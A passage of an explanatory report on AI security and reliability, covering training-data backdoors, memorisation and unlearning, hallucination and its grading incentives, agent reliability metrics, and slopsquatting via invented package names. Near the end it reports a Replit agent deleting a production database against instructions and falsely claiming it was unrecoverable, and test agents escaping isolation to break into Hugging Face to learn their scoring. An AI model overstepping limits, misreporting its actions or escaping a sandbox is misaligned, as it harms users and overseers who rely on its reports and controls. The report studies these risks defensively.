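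An attacker who can only put documents on the web is in a weaker position than a dishonest trainer. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that if a trigger rule enters a model only through the labels of poisoned examples, the attacker cannot make the rule cryptographically hard to reconstruct. Because training on the attacker's examples produces a model that recognises the trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and get a recogniser too. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too complicated for the defender to learn this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this result.

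The theorem is more useful after an incident than before a purchase, because it assumes that the defender already has examples of inputs that set off the backdoor and it concerns reconstructing the trigger rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists.

### Records that leak without a break-in

A model can also reveal parts of its training data when nobody has tampered with that data. If the shop fine-tunes its assistant on old chat logs, the assistant might give a customer's address to a stranger even though the order database is secure.

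For a passage that occurs many times in the training text, pre-training can push the probability of each actual next token close to 1. The probability of reproducing a passage of $n$ tokens exactly is the product of the individual probabilities,

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

If a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 99%, it will reproduce the whole passage about 61% of the time. At 90% per token, that falls to 0.5%. A model that regularly reproduces long passages word for word must therefore give each token a probability close to 100%, and for most prose the only realistic explanation is that it has memorised the text.

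Recent measurements mostly concern books, because researchers can check the output against the original. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Meta's Llama models from version 3 onwards had memorised some books ten times as extensively as the researchers' worst-case estimates. The researchers could rebuild a highly memorised book starting from a single passage of the real text. But most of their measurements tested short passages one at a time, each with the real preceding text as the prompt, so a high score doesn't mean a user could extract the whole book in one go.

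Commercial models also reproduce memorised text, despite their hosts' safeguards. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes attempts to extract fourteen books from four of these models. The researchers usually obtained nearly exact text from at least part of the first chapter, but the output then often departed from the book. Getting Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to continue a book typically cost less than a dollar. Fourteen books are too few to estimate how often extraction succeeds in general, and the researchers decline to rank the models.

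These results also don't show how likely the shop's assistant is to reveal an address, because a famous novel appears online in many copies and quotations, while a customer's address may appear only once in the chat logs. But even a low rate would be a problem, since sending one correct address to the wrong person is a breach of confidentiality.

### Why deletion is not enough

Suppose the customer asks the shop to delete her data. An engineer can remove her row from the order database and repeat the search to confirm that it returns nothing. But deleting her messages from the chat logs doesn't change the model that was trained on them. Each message slightly adjusted a large number of weights, and every later adjustment started from the result, so nobody can subtract her contribution afterwards as a separate item.

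The reliable method is to train the model again without her messages. That may be affordable for a small fine-tuned model but is extremely expensive for a large one. Machine unlearning is the attempt to get the same result more cheaply, by removing the influence of certain data while preserving the model's other abilities. A basic version continues training with a modified objective,

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{keep}}(\theta) - \lambda\, L_{\text{forget}}(\theta).$$

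$L_{\text{keep}}$ is the error on data that the model should still handle well, $L_{\text{forget}}$ is the error on the customer's messages, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second error counts. Training deliberately makes the model worse at predicting her messages.

A model may stop giving out a person's address but still retain it. Studies summarised in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) recovered supposedly forgotten information by rephrasing the question, translating it into another language or adding a jailbreak. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that good scores on the standard tests can give a false sense of security because those tests use straightforward questions.

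The scores that a model gives to possible next tokens can reveal more than its answers do. Even if the assistant now replies that it doesn't know the address, it may still score the right street name above every other street name. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports recovering information from such scores without retraining the model or looking inside it. A host can prevent the most direct form of this attack by returning only finished text.

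Someone who has the weights can often restore the "forgotten" knowledge by briefly retraining the model on related material. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens because existing unlearning methods mostly alter the dominant directions in a model's internal representations, and retraining easily reverses those changes. Their method targets the weaker directions and resisted retraining much better on three datasets. This is progress, but the history of defences against adversarial examples and prompt injection suggests withholding judgement until the method has been tested against attacks designed specifically to defeat it.

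### What is new about it

Tampered inputs and leaked records are old problems. A dishonest programmer could have hidden a rule in the shop's website to approve all his own refunds, and an auditor might have missed it. The problem that may be new is that nobody can locate what training has left in a model by inspecting it.

Inspecting a model can find some backdoors. Microsoft's scanner recovered working triggers, and Khilar read parts of triggers directly from the weights of small models. But the evidence indicates that no existing inspection can establish that a model contains no backdoor, and for a few kinds of network there is a proof that no inspection could. An audit of a large ordinary program seldom establishes that the program has no backdoor either.

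The difference is larger once somebody has found the problem. The auditor can delete the programmer's rule and check the code, but retraining the model on sound tables with blue mugs leaves the same doubt as retraining it on stickered ones. The shop can search its database for every copy of an address, but it can only test the model by asking for the address in different ways, and a more inventive questioner might still get it. Poisoned and memorised data therefore support the premise about repair more strongly than the idea that learned flaws are invisible.

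The training data is therefore worth protecting too. Besides the usual access controls and backups, the shop can record where each photo came from. This is much harder for text collected from the whole web. Hu and colleagues recommend trusted sources and screening, but consider limiting what an agent may do a more practical defence, because nobody can guarantee that the data is clean.

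## Reliability of large models: false answers, inconsistency and errors that accumulate

The furniture shop's assistant can quote the wrong delivery date even when nobody attacks it. With sound training data and an honest prompt, it may still answer wrongly, or answer correctly one day and wrongly the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study, reports that unreliability was the most frequent concern about AI in an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people.

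### Reliability, accuracy, robustness and calibration

Reliability is the degree to which a system does its task correctly, each time, under stated conditions. Average accuracy does not measure this consistency. Suppose two assistants each answer 90% of the shop's questions correctly. One always fails on questions about made-to-order furniture, which make up a tenth of the total, while the other has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any question. The shop can send questions about made-to-order furniture to its staff, but it can't do the same for the second assistant's errors because nobody knows in advance which answers will be wrong.

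Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference by running each task several times. If $p_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$, the outcome consistency over $T$ tasks is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(2p_t-1)^2.$$

The first assistant scores 1 and the second 0.64. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0.

Robustness concerns unusual or hostile inputs, so an assistant can be reliable on ordinary questions without being robust. Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" more broadly, to include robustness to rewordings and technical faults but not to deliberate attacks.

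Calibration is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an assistant states 80% confidence in each of a hundred answers, about eighty should be right. A well-calibrated assistant isn't necessarily reliable. One that states 70% for every answer and gets 70% right is perfectly calibrated, but its figures don't help staff decide which answers to check. To be useful for this, its confidence has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination.

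### Why models make up facts

HKU Business School divides hallucinations, the false content that models present as fact, into two kinds. Factual hallucinations conflict with the real world, while failures of faithfulness contradict the prompt or ignore its instructions. If a shop's assistant has a policy in its prompt that allows 30 days for returns, and it tells a customer 60, that is a failure of faithfulness. If it invents the year a manufacturer was founded, the hallucination is factual.

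Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if known. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. The group, mostly from OpenAI, argues that pre-training makes such false answers likely and that the way developers grade models keeps them from disappearing later.

The first step starts from an easier task, which is to decide whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this, by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues imagine testing it on a mixture, half of it true statements and half random errors. If it misclassifies a share $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ of them ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then the share of errors in the text that the model generates is at least

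$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid statements, $|E|$ is the number of plausible false ones, and $\delta$ measures a kind of miscalibration that pre-training tends to make small. For birthdays $|V|/|E|$ is small too, since each person has 364 wrong dates. A model can learn to recognise spelling mistakes even in words it has rarely seen, because spelling follows patterns. Since birthdays follow no pattern, the classifier can do no better than chance for a person whose birthday is not in the training data. The bound then implies that nearly all the dates the model generates for such people will be wrong.

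How often a pre-trained model hallucinates depends on how many facts its training data contains only once. The reasoning builds on an estimate by Alan Turing. If a collector catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net, the next butterfly has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. Likewise, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of questions drawn from the same source will be about people whose birthdays the text never gave. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a pre-trained model should then hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

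That figure is approximate because the theorem subtracts several terms from the share of facts seen once, including $(35+6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training examples. With perfect calibration and 100 million examples, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18%. With one million examples it is under 8%, and with ten thousand there is no guaranteed minimum.

The theorem also covers only models fitted closely to their training text. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything is useless, but it never states a falsehood. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, therefore says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. It also says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer.

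### How grading rewards guessing

Fine-tuning could teach a model to decline to answer when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined use this scoring. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to choose the one that guesses.

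The proposed remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 3, and "I don't know" scores 0. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.75. A model that is 60% sure loses 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 90% sure gains 0.6. In general, a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

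Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, add that the question itself should state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't. In their example, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made many fewer errors because it often abstained, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

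In a test of a simple safeguard, four leading models each answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers but also eliminated some right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard.

### Is it really the incentives?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject this account in *Incentives or Ontology?*, arguing that hallucination follows from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A transformer continues text according to statistical patterns and has no contact with the world the text describes. Where those patterns are insufficient, it produces something plausible. They say rewards can change how often hallucinations appear but can't remove the cause, and that a transformer has no way to withhold an answer.

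The last point is true only in a narrow sense. The program always produces a next token, but "I don't know" is also a series of tokens. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to produce it, but deny that anything inside the model indicates when it should. There is evidence against this. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which a model's internal activity predicted whether its answer was correct, and the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice answers after pre-training matched its accuracy well.

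Ackermann and Emanuilov also report an experiment in which an outside program compared a model's claims with a structured collection of facts and blocked those that failed the check. The program prevented every false answer in their tests. So outside checks can work where somebody has assembled the facts, but the experiment doesn't rule out other remedies.

A more limited objection is that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of hallucination, missing knowledge and the reward for answering, but have not measured how much each one matters. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes this gap and proposes an experiment to separate the two, comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. Without knowing the size of each effect, it is hard to say how far new grading rules would reduce hallucination.

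*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes the middle position that some hallucination is unavoidable and that grading increases it. Kalai and colleagues are closer to this view than the dispute makes it seem, because half of their argument concerns errors that arise before anyone grades the model.

The theory also relies on a weak definition of a fact. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the earlier framework it builds on, a fact is whatever could appear in the source of the training documents. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it can produce a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. Kalai and colleagues avoid part of the problem by assuming that the training text has no errors. Real training text has many, so they expect real error rates to be higher.

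### How often models hallucinate

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, consists of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. In its October 2026 edition, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. The rate is the share of wrong answers among responses that were not fully correct, rather than among all responses. Argon declined or answered only partly in the other 96% of those cases, which is evidence against the claim that models can't withhold answers.

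The most accurate model in the test, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answered about 22% wrongly, or roughly two thirds of the questions it didn't get right. Carbon's published figures imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable ranks higher on accuracy, but if each wrong answer lost 3 points, Fable would score about 2 points per hundred questions and Carbon about 45. Fable might abstain more often if the question stated that penalty, which the proposed grading would test.

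Hallucination rates have fallen on this test. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported a lowest rate of 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The best net score rose from 33 in an early 2026 edition by Artificial Analysis to 44 and then 54 in later editions, even though the newest edition dropped questions that had become too easy. But a low hallucination rate can mean little. In one edition, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined most questions.

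The software company Vectara measures how faithfully models summarise documents. It gives a model a document and counts how often the summary contains claims that are not in the document. In May 2026 the rate was 1.8% for the best model in its ranking and 6.1% for DeepSeek V3.

In January 2026 CAICT reported much higher figures from its own tests, above 10% for language models and above 30% for multimodal models, which also handle images or sound. It gave these figures in one sentence, without identifying the models or the questions, so readers cannot compare them with other results.

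| Measurement | What counts as the rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, October 2026 | Wrong answers among responses that were not fully correct | 4% for the lowest model |
| Vectara, May 2026 | Summaries with claims absent from the document | 1.8% for the lowest model |
| CAICT, January 2026 | Not stated with the figures | Above 10% for language models, above 30% for multimodal ones |

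CAICT also says that progress in mathematics and programming often comes with lower factual accuracy. Recent results from Artificial Analysis don't fit this claim well, since the best models improved on both knowledge and restraint.

The furniture shop can't infer from these figures how often its assistant will be wrong. That depends on its customers' questions, on whether the search program finds the right document, and on whether the system prompt encourages the model to admit that it doesn't know. The shop would have to test the assistant on its own questions and calculate the share of them that it answers wrongly.

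### The same question, different answers

Answers vary partly because each token is drawn at random. A host can remove this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the token with the highest score, but the answers may still differ.

Rounding is one cause of inconsistent answers. Suppose a computer keeps only four significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, the result rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones. Hosts process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order. When two tokens have almost equal scores, the difference in rounding may decide which ranks higher, and every later token then follows from a different text. An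 engineer can keep the order of calculation constant, though this usually slows the computation.

Variation between a model's answers can be a warning that they are unreliable. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes models that lack the knowledge to answer a question and give incompatible answers when asked again, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the birthday. The safeguard of answering twice relies on this variation, so it fails when a model repeats the same false answer every time, for instance because the error was common in its training text.

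For agents, testers use two measures with confusingly similar names. The first, pass@k, is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The second, pass^k, is the share it solves in all $k$. If a task succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the two are $1-(1-p)^k$ and $p^k$. The shop's two assistants have the same accuracy, but these measures separate them:

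| Assistant | Average accuracy | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails on the same tenth of questions | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Fails on any question one time in ten | 90% | Over 99.9% | 59% |

A developer who reports only pass@k makes the second assistant look nearly perfect. Pass@k can be a fair measure if somebody checks the results, as when a programmer tries five suggested repairs and keeps the one that works. But a customer asking about a refund gets one answer and cannot choose the best of five.

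A tester doesn't know $p$ and has to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If $c$ of $n$ runs on a task succeeded, the estimate is

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

the share of all possible selections of $k$ runs that contain only successes. With eight successes in ten runs and $k=5$, this gives 56/252, or 22%. Raising the observed 80% to the fifth power would give 33%, and that method overestimates on average. The tester then averages the estimates over all tasks.

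### A hundred steps in a row

An agent that handles a complaint may look up the order, read the policy, check a photo, calculate a refund and send an email. If every step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, a task of 100 steps succeeds with probability

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

To complete 99% of such tasks, the agent would need a success rate of 99.99% per step.

In practice, an agent's steps are not independent, because tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose half of the tasks are so easy that every step succeeds, and in the other half each step succeeds 98% of the time. The average is 99% per step. If each task has 100 steps, the agent completes about 57% of them, compared with about 37% if every step had an independent 99% chance of success, because the failures are concentrated in the hard half.

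Agents can also recover from errors. When a program fails its test, a coding agent can read the error message and try again. If it catches and repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of steps leave lasting damage, and about 90% of the 100-step tasks succeed. Other errors carry into later steps. If the agent copies the wrong order number early on, that number stays in the prompt, and each later step may be a correct response to the wrong order. The agent might refund the wrong customer and send her a confirmation without ever receiving an error message.

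Measurements of long tasks show how far actual results depart from the simple formula. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability. In December 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, released the month before, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a wide margin of error, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Users who wanted an 80% success rate instead of 50% therefore had to give the model tasks about a tenth as long. METR has since revised its method, and newer models manage longer tasks.

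If the model failed at the same constant rate per minute on every task, its chance of success would halve every 289 minutes. The 80% horizon would then be $289 \times \log_2(1/0.8)$, or about 93 minutes. The measured horizon was 27 minutes, which means that the model failed on many short tasks while completing many long ones. Task length was therefore a poor guide to success, and a team could not make the model safe to rely on merely by keeping tasks short.

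### Does reliability lag behind capability?

Rabanser and colleagues looked for a trend in reliability across 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web research and file handling, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. They ran each task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. They also reworded the instructions, caused tool failures, changed data formats and asked the agents to rate their own confidence.

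Accuracy rose considerably over the 24 months, while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had been able to solve before. They tended to choose the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order. Larger models were often less consistent than small ones, possibly because they have more ways of solving a task. Many agents coped well with broken tools but did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

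The same study shows clear progress in other areas. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and the newest ones broke far fewer rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Discrimination, a model's ability to tell its successes from its failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse.

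The overall score rose slowly partly because of how Rabanser and colleagues built it. They reasonably report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster, but this leaves one of the areas with the most progress out of the total. Robustness to tool failures and format changes was already near its maximum, so it had little room to rise. The consistency measure can also fall when an agent starts to learn a task. An agent that always fails the task scores 1, while one that succeeds half the time scores 0 because it is harder to predict, even though few users would prefer the agent that always fails.

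METR's figures also complicate the claim. Its first study, in March 2025, found that the 50% and 80% horizons had both doubled about every seven months, with the 80% horizon roughly five times shorter. This suggests that dependable performance had grown as fast as occasional success, from a lower starting point. The tenfold gap for Opus 4.5 suggests that dependable performance is lagging, but that is only one model. The drop in hallucination rates on the Artificial Analysis test is further evidence that some kinds of reliability can improve fast when developers are scored on them.

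The claim that reliability lags is well supported only for repeating a success on the same task, and only on two sets of tasks, with one way of running the agents on each. It is doubtful for calibration and for following rules. Rabanser and colleagues also respond to the objection that better models will solve the problem by themselves, since a perfect model would be perfectly reliable. They reply that this holds only at 100% accuracy, which no current model reaches on realistic tasks, and that below it two equally accurate agents can fail in quite different ways.

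An agent needs to be more reliable when nobody reviews its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues note that programmers have widely adopted coding assistants that make mistakes, since a person can review each suggestion. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a good assistant under those conditions. If a shop lets the same agent pay refunds without review, one task in ten goes wrong and the mistake goes unnoticed.

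## When an unreliable model is a security problem

If a shop's AI refund agent pays the wrong customer, someone has to decide whether the quality team or the security team should handle the error. Whether a model can cause security harm without an attacker depends on that decision.

### Drawing the line at intent

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by intent. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings, and AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks and preserve confidentiality, integrity and availability. A chatbot has a safety problem if gaps in its training data lead it to give wrong medical advice, and a security problem if somebody uses prompt injection to make it write malicious code.

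They argue that the two problems need different tools. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message by a public rule, and Bob repeats the calculation to check whether noise has changed anything. The checksum doesn't help against an attacker, who can alter the message, calculate a new checksum and send both. To detect such tampering, Alice needs a code calculated with a secret key she shares only with Bob.

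An attacker can also trigger an error more often than it would occur by accident, so the average error rate is a poor guide to what an attacker could do. If the assistant quotes far too large a refund for one question in 10,000, and customers ask 10,000 questions a month, the shop can expect about one such mistake a month. A fraudster who has found the question can ask it every day.

Under the strict view, an honest error can matter to security if an adversary could use it. Lin and colleagues describe a vulnerability as a weakness that an adversary can exploit, and accept that a safety flaw can become a security risk, for instance when propagandists take advantage of a model's predictable bias. They don't require an adversary to have caused the error. That requirement would exclude most of classical security, including the invoice page, where the programmer forgot a check but meant no harm.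 The strict view excludes only harm in which no adversary ever appears. There it conflicts with the definition in the U.S. Code, which doesn't require an attacker.

### Reliability and security as relatives

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability as the ability to deliver a service that people can justifiably trust. Its attributes include reliability (continuity of correct service), availability (readiness for correct service) and integrity (absence of improper alterations). Security combines availability and integrity with confidentiality. The two fields had converged as dependability engineers realised that accidental faults were only part of their problem, and security specialists realised that they had concentrated too much on confidentiality.

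The taxonomy describes accidents and attacks with the same chain of causes. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a wrong state somewhere in the system, and a failure occurs when users no longer receive correct service. In the refund agent, the fault might be a learned flaw, the error a wrong order number in the prompt, and the failure the payment to the wrong customer. A vulnerability is an internal fault that allows an external fault, malicious or not, to do harm.

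This similarity doesn't make every failure a security failure. Avižienis and colleagues count reliability as an attribute of dependability but not as one of the three attributes of security. A false answer is a reliability failure, and whether it also affects security depends on its other effects.

The Chinese classification is broader. TC260 lists unreliable output as an inherent risk and also names hallucinations and wrong decisions as threats to people's safety and property. That doesn't help a company decide which errors its security staff should handle.

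### Three tests

A practical rule can look at what an error does or makes possible, whatever its cause:

- **Exploitation:** can someone deliberately use the error to harm others or gain something they shouldn't have?
- **Property:** does the error itself break the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information?
- **Protection:** does it remove a safeguard that other people rely on?

An error is a security problem if it meets any of these conditions. The exploitation test keeps the correct part of the strict view. The property test follows the legal definition and doesn't require an attacker, but it works only if "integrity" keeps its classical meaning. If integrity meant truth, every false answer would violate it, and the test couldn't separate security problems from other errors.

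The protection test is for errors that the other two miss. Suppose an agent clearing disk space switches off the log of who opened which invoice. All the invoices are still there, unchanged, and nobody has seen one they shouldn't have. Switching off the log doesn't let an intruder in, but if one gets in some other way, the shop may never find out whose invoices they read.

### Invented package names

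Programmers seldom write all their code themselves. They install packages, which are bundles of code that others have published, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. To install a package, a programmer types a short command that includes its name, and the package can run code on the programmer's computer. Anyone can publish a package under a name that isn't already taken.

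Language models that write code sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. The install command fails if nobody has registered the name, but if an attacker has registered it for a malicious package, the command installs the attacker's code. People call this attack slopsquatting, after "AI slop" and typosquatting, an older trick that relies on typing mistakes.

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave 16 models thousands of programming tasks, some from Stack Overflow and some written by a language model from descriptions of popular packages. All 16 models wrote Python and 14 also wrote JavaScript, producing 576,000 code samples in total. The researchers collected package names from installation commands in the answers, and also asked each model which packages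 its code needed and which the task needed. They then checked the names against full lists of the packages on the two registries.

Of 2.23 million recommended packages, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. These had 205,474 different names. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the openly available ones. These figures may be slightly too low, because a name that an attacker had already registered would have counted as real.

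Spracklen and colleagues took 500 tasks that had produced an invented name and repeated each ten times. In 43% of cases the same name came back every time, and in 39% it never did. Unlike many hallucinations, these names don't depend mainly on random sampling, since the tokens the model scores highest can form an invented name.

Recurrence is what makes the error exploitable. Suppose $n$ developers ask similar questions, a share $h$ of the answers contains an invented name, and a share $r$ of those contains the particular name an attacker has registered. The expected number of developers who receive that name is

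$$n \, h \, r.$$

If 1,000 developers each get one answer from a model and $h = 5\%$, 50 answers contain an invented name. If the model picked each name at random from 10,000 equally likely ones, an attacker who had registered one of them would expect it to appear in 0.005 answers. If the model always invented the same name, and the attacker had registered it, it would appear in all 50. The error rate is 5% in both cases, so readers of a quality report that gave only this rate could not tell whether an attacker could easily exploit the errors.

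The obvious defence is to check whether a package recommended by a model exists. This catches an invented name that nobody has registered, but not an attack in which someone has published a malicious package under that name. Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026) recommends also checking the publisher, the release history and the other packages it needs, which takes more work but gives an attacker more to fake.

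Spracklen and colleagues reduced the rate of invented packages by changing the model or its prompt. Fine-tuning one DeepSeek model on valid answers cut its rate from 16.14% to 2.66%, but also lowered its score on a standard coding test from 51.4% to 25.3%. Adding information about real packages to the prompt reduced the rate to 12.24% without changing the model.

#### Newer models and real registrations

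Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the experiment with five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, which is close to the rate for commercial models in 2024. DeepSeek's openly available model was no longer much worse than the rest, but not all open models do this well. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average rate of 24.7% in Python for eight models, some of them very small.

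Churilov's figures also show how easily such studies overcount. He first reported 127 names that all five models invented, then corrected the number to 104. Python code often refers to a package by a different name from the one used to install it, and for most of the names he removed, the models had used the correct one.

He then tracked 2,282 invented names for about six months. Someone registered 25 of them, about 1%, and at least one of the new packages contained malware. He didn't inspect most of the others, and researchers also register names to keep attackers away. His list had been online by accident for most of that time, but the published names were not registered noticeably more often than the rest. The comparison was too small to rule out a modest effect. These results are evidence against a rush of attackers, but the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware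 until the registries removed it.

A few package names invented by models have spread widely. Aikido, a security company, describes how a researcher named Lanyado registered huggingface-cli, a name that models kept inventing, for a harmless package. The package was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months, and the Chinese company Alibaba had copied the installation command into its public instructions. Aikido researcher Charlie Eriksen registered another invented name, react-codeshift, in January 2026. It seems to be a blend of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. According to Mynavi News, the name first appeared in AI-written instructions for agents and spread to 237 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub through copies of those instructions. Download counts don't measure how many people followed a model's advice, but they show that harmful versions of these packages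 could have reached many computers.

Evidence of criminal use is thinner. Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem* describes PhantomRaven, uncovered in autumn 2025, as one of the first large malware campaigns in which researchers recognised this naming pattern. A plausible name doesn't prove that any victim got it from a model. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that researchers have demonstrated that invented names can lead popular AI assistants to run an attacker's code.

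An invented package name is exploitable if it recurs, an outsider can register it, and people install it without checking. Outsiders cannot register four of Churilov's 104 names because they belong to a part of npm that one organisation controls. A registry can also block a name, which removes the danger without changing the model.

### Insecure code written by models

A model that recommends only real packages can still write code with a security hole. If the furniture shop has a model write its invoice page, the code may lack the same check that the programmer forgot. This flaw passes the protection test, because every customer relies on the check, and it passes the exploitation test once the page is online. Even without an attacker, a customer who mistypes her invoice number could see somebody else's bill.

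Spracklen and colleagues cite a study by Pearce and colleagues in which GitHub's Copilot, an early code-writing assistant, produced code with well-known types of vulnerability 40% of the time. Pearce and colleagues chose tasks in which such vulnerabilities are likely, so the figure isn't the share of all generated code that is insecure, and it is also old. Spracklen and colleagues mention another finding that may be less dated, that programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and overestimated its security.

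However often models currently write vulnerable code, each vulnerability is an ordinary one that an engineer can find and patch. The model's tendency to write such code is a learned flaw, but as long as somebody reviews the code, a software team can handle each instance the way it already handles its own programmers' mistakes.

### A deleted database and a broken test boundary

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, an online programming service. He reported that the agent deleted the application's production database, which held live records on more than a thousand executives and companies, although he had told it not to change anything. The agent also generated a false message that the deletion could not be undone, but he recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced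 that the service would automatically keep development and production databases separate.

The data was unavailable until Lemkin restored it, so the case passes the property test even though nobody attacked anything. Integrity is harder to judge. Avižienis and colleagues specify that for security, an "improper" alteration means an unauthorised one. The database had accepted the agent's command as authorised, but the agent's user had expressly forbidden it. The false statement about recovery would be a plain mistake in an answer to a general question about databases, but here it could have prolonged the loss of the data if Lemkin had believed it.

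The instruction to change nothing gave little protection because it was only text in a prompt. A database account without permission to delete would have stopped the command, however the agent interpreted its instructions. The announced separation of databases likewise limits the damage without making the model more reliable.

A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. According to reports by OpenAI and METR, the agents were supposed to be isolated. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the break-in, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

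This case is hard to classify by intent, because no person had decided to attack Hugging Face, and Lin and colleagues list only people and organisations as examples of adversaries. It looks like a safety failure for OpenAI, whose systems did something the company had not intended, but it was a break-in for Hugging Face, whose staff had to respond as they would to any other. Under the tests, the result is the same for both companies, because someone's systems were accessed without authorisation and the isolation that outsiders relied on had failed.

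### Where the premise holds

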